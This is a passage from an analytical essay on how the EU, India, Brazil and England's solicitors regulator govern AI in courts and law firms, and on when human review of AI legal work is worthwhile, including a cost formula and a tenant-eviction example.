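The Act's bans are stricter than its high-risk rules, and some already apply. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI that predicts, based solely on profiling or an assessment of personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The 2026 amendment did not weaken this ban. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, notes that the EU rolled back nothing already in force.

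The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. The ban clearly covers a score based on a man's age, neighbourhood and family, but not software that supports a person's assessment of someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. COMPAS, the score in *Loomis*, falls between these cases because it combines earlier arrests with answers about education and work. A court might treat the arrests as verifiable facts, or it might regard the whole score as profiling. Even if the ban did not apply to COMPAS, the tool would probably be high-risk, since Annex III also lists tools that assess the risk of reoffending for law enforcement.

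### Garfield, a law firm run on AI

On May 6, 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law. Philip Young, a commercial litigator, founded the firm with a quantum physicist. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* reports that businesses use the firm's AI system to pursue debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court, and that other law firms can offer the service under their own names.

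A flooring company with an unpaid £3,000 invoice might start with a polite reminder. If the customer ignores it, the system can draft the claim form, reply to the documents that come back, write a settlement letter and guide the company through the process up to trial. New Law Journal's *AI law firm gets regulatory approval* (2025) reports that the firm charges £2 per letter and acts only for claimants.

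The Solicitors Regulation Authority's review of Garfield.Law took eight months, according to The Legal AI Index's *Garfield.Law*. The firm's system may not propose case law, because of the risk of hallucination, and it needs the client's approval before each step. Named solicitors remain accountable for the firm's work. If the system misses a deadline, the client can complain to a regulated firm and claim compensation from it, whereas a business that relied on an ordinary chatbot would probably have nobody to claim against.

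The client's approval is a limited safeguard. The owner of the flooring company can confirm the invoice amount but may not notice that a letter fails to answer the customer's legal argument. The Law Society of Scotland's *Authorising the algorithm* describes the firm's structure as starting with human oversight, not human input. This oversight, known as having a human in the loop, works only if someone who understands the law checks enough of the output.

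The limits on Garfield also conflict with Li's ranking. Li ranks legal research as more automatable than negotiation, yet Garfield's system is allowed to write a settlement letter but not to suggest case law. The SRA was evidently concerned about the likely errors. A client can read an offer to accept £2,500 and reject it, but is unlikely to know whether a cited case exists, and an invented one could mislead the court.

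The SRA's chief executive predicted that Garfield would be the first of many such firms. In February 2026 the SRA authorised another, LawFairy, which uses AI to analyse clients' eligibility for visas and routes to citizenship. Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, writes that the regulator's approach currently has no parallel elsewhere in the world. LawFairy's work has higher stakes than collecting £3,000 for a business, because a client given wrong visa advice could lose the right to stay in the country.

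### India's draft

India's draft court rules are stricter about some uses of AI and more encouraging about others. The Supreme Court of India published its *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026) for comment on June 3. They would cover every court and tribunal in the country once the relevant chief justices brought them into force. An association of Supreme Court lawyers urged caution in July, according to LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026). On November 24, the Hindi newspaper Jagran still called them draft rules in an article on how AI is changing Indian courts.

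Courts are already using AI without waiting for such rules. Jagran reports that Kerala's High Court requires courts across the state to record witness statements with a tool called Adalat AI, and that some judges use AI for research and for dictating orders.

The draft lists permitted uses, including anonymisation, translation, transcription, legal research and summaries of documents. Each needs written approval and supervision by a nominated officer, and a person must check translations against the original. Any use not on the list needs its own approval. But the draft creates a presumption in favour of responsible adoption, so a court that refuses a tool must record its reasons.

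A further list sets out prohibitions that no authority may relax. No court may reach a decision through an algorithm alone, and nobody may use AI to score a person's risk of reoffending, fleeing or missing court, or to judge whether a witness is credible. The ban on risk scores would rule out COMPAS and the bail score tested in Dane County, whatever information they used. Courts would lose little, judging by the evidence from Dane County, where the score did not measurably improve judges' decisions. But judges deciding bail would still have to predict whether the accused will turn up, and their hunches are harder to audit than a score.

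The draft allows AI to advise on a sentence if a judge evaluates the advice independently. This is hard to reconcile with the ban on risk scores. A model that proposes 14 months for a burglary may have taken the burglar's chance of reoffending into account without stating a number, and the judge might not be able to tell.

The rule against unexplainable systems in matters that may affect a person's rights or liberty has a similar problem. The draft counts a system as explainable if it can give an understandable account of the factors and reasoning behind its output. COMPAS would struggle to meet this test because its weights are secret, but a language model would pass easily, even if its account did not describe how it actually produced the output.

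The draft states responsibility more bluntly than the EU Act. An official who uses AI is solely accountable for the resulting decision and may not blame a hallucination, even for an invented case like the one in *FJL v TGO*. Officials must take reasonable care to verify what AI produces, but the responsible officer may skip verification if they give reasons in writing. In a busy court, that exception could become routine.

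Under the draft, AI tools that assist courts also may not predict the outcome of disputes. Courts therefore could not offer even non-binding predictions like those that helped Mexican workers settle.

### Brazil's resolution

Brazil's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025), issued by the Conselho Nacional de Justiça, which oversees the country's courts, prohibits systems whose results people cannot review. It also prohibits systems that assess people's traits or behaviour to predict crime or reoffending as part of the reasoning for a judicial decision, or that rank people to judge how plausible their claims or testimony are.

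The Conselho Nacional de Justiça's *Anexo da Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025), the annex to these rules, sorts the remaining uses into high and low risk. Weighing evidence, classifying facts as crimes and concluding how the law applies to particular facts are high-risk. Transcription, anonymisation and summaries are low-risk under human supervision. Writing text to support a ruling is also low-risk if the judge supplies the instructions, particularly on the merits, and is responsible for the final version.

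Thus the same chatbot can fall into either class, depending on how it is used. The use is high-risk if the judge in the floor dispute asks it who should win, but low-risk if she decides for the tenant and then asks it to write up her reasons. A similar distinction helped to save Reynolds's arbitration award.

If a system is classified as high-risk, the court must assess its impact and publish the conclusions. Judges may pay for a commercial chatbot themselves if their court does not provide a suitable system, but they may not use an outside chatbot for high-risk purposes. They also may not give it confidential documents unless someone has anonymised or otherwise protected them. Judges remain fully responsible for the decision, whatever tool they use.

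Brazil's rule protects the judge's authority better than the quality of her reasons, because the council has made a riskier way of using a chatbot easier than a safer one. Telling the chatbot which side should win counts as low-risk, although it can hide the weakness of that side's case. Asking for the best arguments against her provisional view is safer, but it might count as high-risk if the answer reached a conclusion on how the law applied to the tenant's case.

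### Task, stakes or user

The three sets of court rules treat the same tasks as follows:

| Task for a court | EU AI Act | India (draft) | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymising judgments | Not high-risk | Permitted with approval | Low risk |
| Translating a filing | Probably not high-risk | Permitted with approval if a person checks it | Not listed, probably low risk |
| Summarising evidence | Depends on whether the software evaluates it | Permitted with approval | Low risk, unless the software weighs the evidence |
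| Drafting a ruling | High-risk | Not listed; needs approval and is only advisory | Low risk on the judge's instructions; otherwise high |
| Proposing a settlement | Probably high-risk if it involves legal analysis | Not listed; needs approval and may not predict the outcome | Not listed; high risk if it applies law to the facts |
| Predicting reoffending | Banned if based solely on profiling; otherwise probably high-risk | Banned | Banned as part of the reasoning for a decision |

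All three leave the final decision to a person and treat clerical work more leniently than applying the law. To that extent, lawmakers have adopted something like the gradient. The SRA's approach to Garfield is similar in one respect, since it also has a named person answer for the result.

The EU and Brazil classify systems mainly by task, but the user matters almost as much. If Garfield operated in an EU country, its software could draft a claim for an undisputed £3,000 debt without falling under point 8(a), because it works for the creditor. Software that drafted the court's order to pay the same debt would be high-risk. The legal question is equally simple in both cases, but only the court can compel the debtor to pay.

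Stakes play a fairly small part in these rules. Point 8(a) puts a draft order about a small debt in the same class as a draft murder verdict. India's draft comes closer to grading by stakes, since it requires stronger safeguards where a use of AI threatens someone's liberty or other rights. Brazil's council considers stakes when it revises its classes, including whether the harm would be difficult to reverse, a factor close to Li's criterion of irreversibility. Garfield's £10,000 limit keeps the stakes low, but the SRA also authorised LawFairy, which suggests that it does not regard low stakes as essential.

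None of these rules uses relational judgment as a general criterion. India and Brazil come closest, by restricting machines that assess witnesses. An AI mediator's class under the EU Act does not depend on how well it gains a frightened tenant's trust. The rules lack this criterion partly because lawmakers were writing mainly for judges, whose power does not depend on whether the parties like them. Another reason may be that a regulator can check whether software drafts rulings much more easily than whether it understands people.

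The widest disagreement is about drafting. Northon Salomão De Oliveira argues, in a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), that a court's power to bind people depends on reasons that a human judge "has authored and can defend". By that test, Brazil's low-risk class may allow too much, because a judge can decide the case and still let a machine author the reasons. The test would also cast doubt on rulings that clerks draft, unless adopting another person's reasons counts as authorship. A judge who has rewritten a draft and can answer questions about it seems to fulfil the purpose of the requirement, whether a clerk or a machine wrote the first version.

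The losing side can challenge a court's reasons more easily if it knows that AI wrote them. India's draft would require courts to declare their use of AI in a standard form. In Brazil, a judge may choose whether to mention it in the ruling, but the court's system must automatically record any use of generative AI to help write one. Those records could show how often judges rely on AI drafts, which confidential surveys can only estimate. But a tenant who wants to know whether a chatbot wrote the judgment against her would still need the judge to tell her or the court to open its records.

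## Deciding how much of a legal task to automate

Regulators can ban a use of AI or set conditions on it, but within those limits a court, law firm or legal aid office still has to decide how much work to give to software. The gradient suggests a simple policy: automate tasks that resemble document review, and leave people in charge of those that resemble sentencing. The policy is hard to follow because legal tasks differ in several ways at once. Besides the three kinds of judgment, it matters whether anyone can undo a mistake, how easily anyone can check the result, and whether the people affected agreed to the method. Rough ratings look like this:

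| Task | Relational judgment | Normative judgment | Accountable judgment | Can anyone undo a mistake? | Ease of checking | Consent of those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | Low | Medium | High | Partly, before trial | Easy, by sampling | Only if the opponent accepts the protocol |
| Research and citation | Low | Low to medium | High | Until filing | Easy for whether a case exists, slower for what it supports | No |
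| Small debt claims | Low | Low | High | Often, before judgment | Mixed: the client knows the debt but not the law | Creditor only |
| Documents-only arbitration | Low | Medium | High | Rarely | Hard | Yes, sometimes through standard terms |
| Deciding a point of law and writing the judgment | Low | Medium to high | High | On appeal | Easy under a clear rule, hard under a vague standard | No |
| Sentencing and parole | Medium | High | High | Partly; nobody can give back time served | Hard | No |
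| Mediation | High | Medium | Low | Until the parties sign | Hard | Yes, unless one side is coerced |
| Checking a contract against a playbook | Low | Low | Medium | Until signing | Easy | Yes |
| Bespoke negotiation | High | Medium | Medium | Until signing | Hard | Yes |

A lawyer could reasonably move some of these ratings up or down, but no plausible change would put the tasks in a single order. Mediation takes a lot of relational judgment but little accountable judgment, because a mediator cannot impose a result. Citing cases takes little relational judgment but a lot of accountable judgment. Mediation would be one of the safest tasks to automate if consent mattered most, but one of the riskiest if ease of checking did.

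Performing a legal task well doesn't give an AI system the authority to decide cases. In Posner and Saran's war-crimes experiment, GPT-4o followed precedent more closely than the federal judges did, but it still had no authority to decide a real appeal.

Li's five characteristics have the same problem. Sentencing and trial strategy are high on different ones, so nobody can rank the two tasks without deciding which characteristics matter more. Li's rule of thumb is that people should lead any task that is high on at least three. But trial strategy is high on only two in Li's chart, so the rule leaves it out even though Li considers it resistant to automation. Counting also treats the characteristics as equal, when one of them can be decisive. For example, confirming the delivery of a landlord's claim may need a person only because someone has to sign for it.

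Most tasks also contain steps of different kinds. In document review, only coding the documents is close to mechanical, unlike setting the criteria or signing the response. Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues argue in *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) that AI takes over some of a job's tasks more often than the whole job. A legal task can be divided in the same way, so a decision about automation should usually cover a single step.

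### Li's case against review after the fact

A common compromise is to put a human in the loop to approve, change or reject what AI produces. Li thinks this fails when a task demands a lot of judgment. Suppose software drafts a ruling that the tenant's worn floor was not in "reasonable condition". To check the draft, the judge has to decide what the phrase requires of a floor that old, just as she would have without the software. But she also has a finished argument for one side, and perhaps a full list of other cases waiting, which makes it easy to approve the draft.

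Li argues that reviewers tend to accept what a machine recommends. Li also regards judging as a single activity that includes interpreting the norm, making the decision and answering for it, so a person who only approves the result has not done the task. More careful reviewers would solve the first problem but not the second.

Li therefore wants a human in the lead, meaning that a person does the task and decides, while AI supplies analysis, possible scenarios and drafts. Drafts complicate this, because a draft that the judge reads before making up her mind is in effect a recommendation, and nobody can tell from the finished judgment whether the draft or her decision came first.

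The argument about judging is also too strong if taken literally. Appeal judges exercise judgment even though they review finished decisions. Li could answer that they review cases a person has already judged, not a machine's draft. That is a good reason to insist that a person decide the case, but a careful reviewer of the draft might be that person.

### What happens when people review machines

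Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies on how officials should oversee algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green found little evidence that any of these approaches protects people. An agency can get around the restriction by having an employee approve each decision. Discretion helps only if people overrule the algorithm when it is mistaken, but in most of the research Green reviewed, they tended to overrule recommendations they should have followed. None of the policies defined "meaningful" human involvement.

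Green also finds a contradiction in *Loomis*. If judges may use a risk score only when it leaves the sentence unchanged, they have no reason to use it, because a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them.

Oversight rules can also shift blame onto the reviewer. Detroit police wrongly arrested a man after a false face-recognition match. The police chief blamed the investigators' sloppy work, although he admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible, because they chose and supplied the system. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly warns against scapegoating reviewers, who often have no control over the failures.

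Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, describe a mistake behind many of these rules that they call the MABA-MABA trap, after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they notice something an algorithm does badly and add a person to compensate. Crootof and colleagues think lawmakers should instead decide what role the person is to play and regulate the person and the machine as one system. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, doubts the requirement for a different reason. She finds it puzzling that lawmakers want a human in the loop despite strong evidence that automation works in high-stakes fields such as health care and transport.

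The strength of automation bias depends on the reviewer and the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct an error when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Most of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, or experts doing unfamiliar work. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks similar to their usual work.

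Judges with risk scores are a partial exception to Li's psychological claim. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on such tools, finds that judges often overrule them and shows no pattern of over-reliance. In Virginia, the scores' influence on sentences shrank over time. But judges who overrule a score do not necessarily improve on it. In a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, which the review covers, some judges outperformed the algorithm and others did worse. The better judges responded to facts such as aggravating circumstances, while the worse ones were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, a weak predictor of misconduct before trial.

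A score is also easier to disregard than a well-argued draft. In *The art of judging in the era of AI* (2026), Karin Schwartz, a California judge, warns of "discretion flattening". As legal AI makes fewer obvious errors, she expects its persuasive analysis to leave judges less room to think independently. Studies of risk scores cannot test this prediction, because a score comes without an argument.

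### A test on default judgments

The best evidence that review can work comes from a task that requires little normative judgment. When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, the court may enter a default judgment for the plaintiff, but it should first check that the plaintiff's papers meet the legal requirements. In Los Angeles, court attorneys have about four minutes per debt case for this check. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the plaintiff should have corrected before judgment.

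An assistant built on GPT-4.1 checks seven requirements in debt cases, such as whether the plaintiff sued within four years of the last payment. It looks for relevant quotations and tables, confirms that they appear in the original filing, and only then writes a recommendation with links to them. In a randomised experiment, 66 law students reviewed debt cases with or without the assistant. Average accuracy across the requirements was about 94% with it and 88% without it, and students with the assistant were 26% faster.

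Students did more than approve the assistant's answers. They accepted some wrong recommendations that they would probably have avoided by working alone, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. Students with the assistant were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though the difference was not statistically significant.

There is less evidence on the most serious defects. Only 11 of the reviews involved a defect that should have blocked judgment, and the reported rates imply that students caught nine with the assistant and eight without. Court attorneys also have more experience than the students and less time. The result is still evidence against a general claim that review after the fact fails. It does not affect Li's main argument, because a page in the file can usually settle when somebody last made a payment but not whether a floor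 is in reasonable condition.

### Conditions for useful review

For a question like the floor, the reviewer should form a view before seeing the machine's. Green is sceptical of oversight in general but reports that asking people for a preliminary decision can improve how they use an algorithm. Judge Rodriguez decides before he asks AI for a draft. He told Minnesota Lawyer (2026) that he does his own preparation and that AI is "just an extra set of eyes".

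A reviewer with a good first answer may also need the confidence to keep it. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a randomised trial in which about 100 law students worked on a legal memo. Those who used AI to synthesise the sources did better at that stage and on a later analysis done without AI. At the end, everyone used AI to revise a memo, which often improved weak memos but sometimes made strong ones worse.

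Reviewers also need enough time. Judging from the figures in the default-judgment experiment, a student needed nearly six minutes to check all seven requirements alone and a little over four with the assistant. The Los Angeles court already spends about as long as the assisted check took, but it would lose the benefit of the assistant if it then gave each attorney more cases.

Good design can make checking faster. In *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, researchers showed legal professionals a prototype that keeps the whole document on the screen and fades the less important words. A reader can then see what a summary would have left out, which might be a tenant's only email about damp.

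A reviewer must also be free to overrule the machine. Louisiana's parole board cannot do so when a prisoner's risk score is too high. Formal permission may not be enough, because some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for each override. This may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes overruling the machine more work than agreeing with it. According to *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (2025), Article 14(4)(b) of the EU AI Act explicitly addresses automation bias as part of the oversight duty for high-risk systems. Warning reviewers about the bias will have limited effect, since the research Green cites found that it persists after training.

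Finally, someone has to monitor how often reviewers disagree with the software, although a low rate is hard to interpret, as it is for AI-drafted arbitration awards. Britain's data protection regulator and others have warned that if reviewers agree with the software too often, the decision is automated in practice. But setting a target for overrides would be a poor remedy, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting good recommendations. It would be better to have a second person decide a random sample of cases without seeing the software's answer, and compare the results.

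Public approval cannot replace this monitoring. Chen and colleagues found that participants were satisfied even with minimal human review, and warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed process look legitimate.

### When routine review pays

Review costs money, and a simple calculation can show when it is worth doing routinely. Let *e* be the share of the software's outputs that contain an error, *d* the share of those errors that reviewers catch, *L* the loss from each error they miss, and *c* the cost of reviewing one output. Each review prevents an average loss of *e* × *d* × *L*, so it pays when

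*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a firm uses software to draft debt claims, and 5% of the drafts contain an error. A missed error costs $2,000 and a review costs $40. Without review, errors cost an average of $100 per claim. Reviewers who catch 60% of the errors save an average of $60 per claim, which is more than the review costs. If they catch only 20%, they save $20, and the firm loses an average of $20 on each review. Review saves money only if reviewers catch more than 40% of the errors.

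Reviewers can also spoil correct work, as some of the Minnesota students did. If reviewers wrongly change 2% of the correct drafts, and each of those changes also costs $2,000, the average loss is 0.95 × 0.02 × $2,000, or $38 per claim. Even reviewers who catch 60% of the errors then save a net $22 per claim, which is less than the cost of the review.

Better software weakens the case for checking every claim. If the error rate falls to 1%, errors cost an average of $20 per claim, so a $40 review would not be worth paying for even if it caught every error. The firm would do better to check a sample and return to full review if the error rate rises.

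How much to automate also depends on whose losses count. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) attributes lawyers' checking of AI-written briefs to sanctions and other penalties, which make missing an error worse for the lawyer than checking for it. A company that buys old debts and sues on them may face no such penalty if the debtor never responds. It could decide that review isn't worthwhile because most of the loss from a wrong claim falls on someone else.

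People may also misjudge the error rate. For *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had come across fabricated citations several times scored 4.2 out of 5 for checking AI's work, compared with 2.8 for those who had never come across one. These experiences may have made students more careful, but careful students would also find more fabrications.

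The figures in the debt example are illustrative, and the formula works badly when errors are connected. Li mentions the British Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led courts to wrongly convict more than 900 people who ran local branches. A reviewer who took each case separately and trusted the software's records every time could have repeated the same mistake hundreds of times. The formula also does not account for who is allowed to decide. A court could not let software impose sentences even if checking the drafts took more effort than it was worth.

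### Choosing an arrangement for each step

A workable procedure starts by splitting the task into steps. For each step, someone then asks whether AI does it well, whether anyone can check the result at a reasonable cost, and whether a machine may make the decision. The answers point to one of four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Where it fits | Example | Evidence that would change the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
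| Full automation with sampling | AI does the step well and mistakes are cheap to correct | Putting documents in date order | Samples reveal more errors, or errors that mostly harm one group |
| Human in the loop | Single errors are costly, but a reviewer can check each result against a source | Checking a request for default judgment | Reviewers miss planted errors, or errors become so rare that sampling is enough |
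| Human in the lead, with AI checking | The step depends on a contested standard or a relationship, or a person has a duty to decide | A judge writes a ruling, then has software look for facts she missed | Blind comparisons show that the AI's suggestions make good work worse |
| No AI | The law forbids it, it would endanger someone, or tests find no benefit | Asking a frightened partner in private whether she really wants to settle | The law changes, or a trial shows a clear benefit without added danger |

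If the law reserves a step for a judge, that step cannot be fully automated, however good and easy to check the software is. Some other uses may be off limits even if the software tests well. R Street's *Due Processing* reproduces risk tiers from the National Center for State Courts, an American organisation that advises courts, and one tier covers tasks for which courts should not use AI.

Green proposes a simpler scheme for government decisions, based on how much discretion a decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, the agency can rely mostly on the algorithm. If the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should decide alone unless tests show that the algorithm improves their decisions. Green also puts the burden of proof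 on the agency, which would have to test people and software together before adoption, publish the results and obtain public approval. This burden seems right for a court or a parole board, whose decisions bind people who never agreed to the software, but it would be excessive for a company comparing its own contracts with a playbook.

Splitting a task also helps when one tool can do many things. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) tested this in Pakistan with JudgeGPT, a chatbot that draws on Pakistani judgments and statutes. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to receive the chatbot with training in using it, the chatbot with a general course on technology and law, or only the general course. Judges kept the power to decide throughout.

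Judges with the specific training used the chatbot about four times as much as those with the general course. They also used it more for improving and summarising text, and less for open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to verify. In a district with a typical share of these judges, courts resolved about 6.3% more cases a year, and appeals fell slightly. These results suggest that a court can work faster by using AI for steps that judges can check. They do not show that the judges decided more cases correctly, since people fail to appeal for many reasons.

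### A tenant facing eviction without a lawyer

Suppose the landlord now sues to evict the tenant for withholding rent over the damp, and she can't afford a lawyer. Worledge and colleagues report that about three quarters of civil cases in American state courts involve at least one person who can't afford a lawyer. In Los Angeles, defendants respond to only 6% of debt collection cases. If the tenant doesn't respond either, the court may order her to leave without hearing about the damp.

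A fair test of an AI tool would therefore compare it with the help she would otherwise get, which may be none. That lowers the standard, but bad help can still be worse than none. A clumsy answer to the landlord's claim, filed on time, is usually better than no answer. But if a chatbot wrongly tells her that she does not have to attend the hearing, she may be worse off than if she had never asked.

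She is also a weak reviewer. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) analyses 153 accounts that people posted on Reddit about using AI for legal problems. A minority compared answers from several models, and some asked other Reddit users before acting. Most accounts mentioned no checking. Some of these people may have checked without saying so, but a tool for tenants should not depend on users checking its answers.

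Legal Design Lab's *Legal Tasks for AI in the Access to Justice Domain* (2025), a list from a Stanford group, separates legal help into tasks such as explaining a court notice, filling in a form and reviewing a settlement. The tenant's case might divide as follows:

| Step | If a legal aid office can help | If nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the notice | AI explains it and staff confirm the deadline | AI explains it and tells her to confirm the deadline with the court |
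| Putting messages, photographs and payments in order | AI does it and she corrects it | The same |
| Filling in the response form | AI drafts it and staff check it | AI drafts it from fixed questions and she checks the facts |
| Choosing a defence | A lawyer advises and uses AI to look for omissions | AI explains the options with links to official guidance |
| Answering a settlement offer | A lawyer advises and she decides | AI explains the terms and she decides |

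The deadline is worth checking with the court even if the software rarely gets it wrong. If a missed deadline costs her $10,000 and the software makes a mistake 1% of the time, the average loss is $100, while a phone call to the court might take $5 worth of her time. She can check the timeline of messages herself, because she was there and can see what is missing. An office that helps thousands of tenants can also sample the software's work to find recurring errors, which a single tenant can't do.

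Choosing a defence is the hardest step to leave to AI. Some places let a tenant withhold rent only after written notice, or only if she pays it to the court, so advice that is right in one city can get her evicted in another. If the office has only 20 minutes of a lawyer's time for her, it should probably use them on this choice, with the timeline and a draft form already prepared. If no lawyer is available, the software can still show her what the official guidance requires and urge her to respond on time. It should not encourage her to keep withholding rent unless someone has checked that the law allows it.

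The court can also help the tenant, even if she never responds to the eviction case. Worledge and colleagues suggest that an assistant like theirs could help court staff check eviction defaults, which requires comparing the lease, the rent ledger and other papers. It might flag a ledger that charges her twice for March, and a person would decide what to do. It could not flag the damp in her home if nobody had told the court about it.

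A legal aid office could test this division of work when it has too few lawyers for everyone, by randomly offering some tenants the AI tool alone and others the tool with a short call to a lawyer. It could then compare how many in each group responded on time, kept their homes or left on terms they could afford. If the groups did equally well, the office could move its lawyers from advice calls to hearings. If tenants with the tool alone filed more forms but lost their homes more often, the office would have reason to keep a lawyer involved in choosing the defence.
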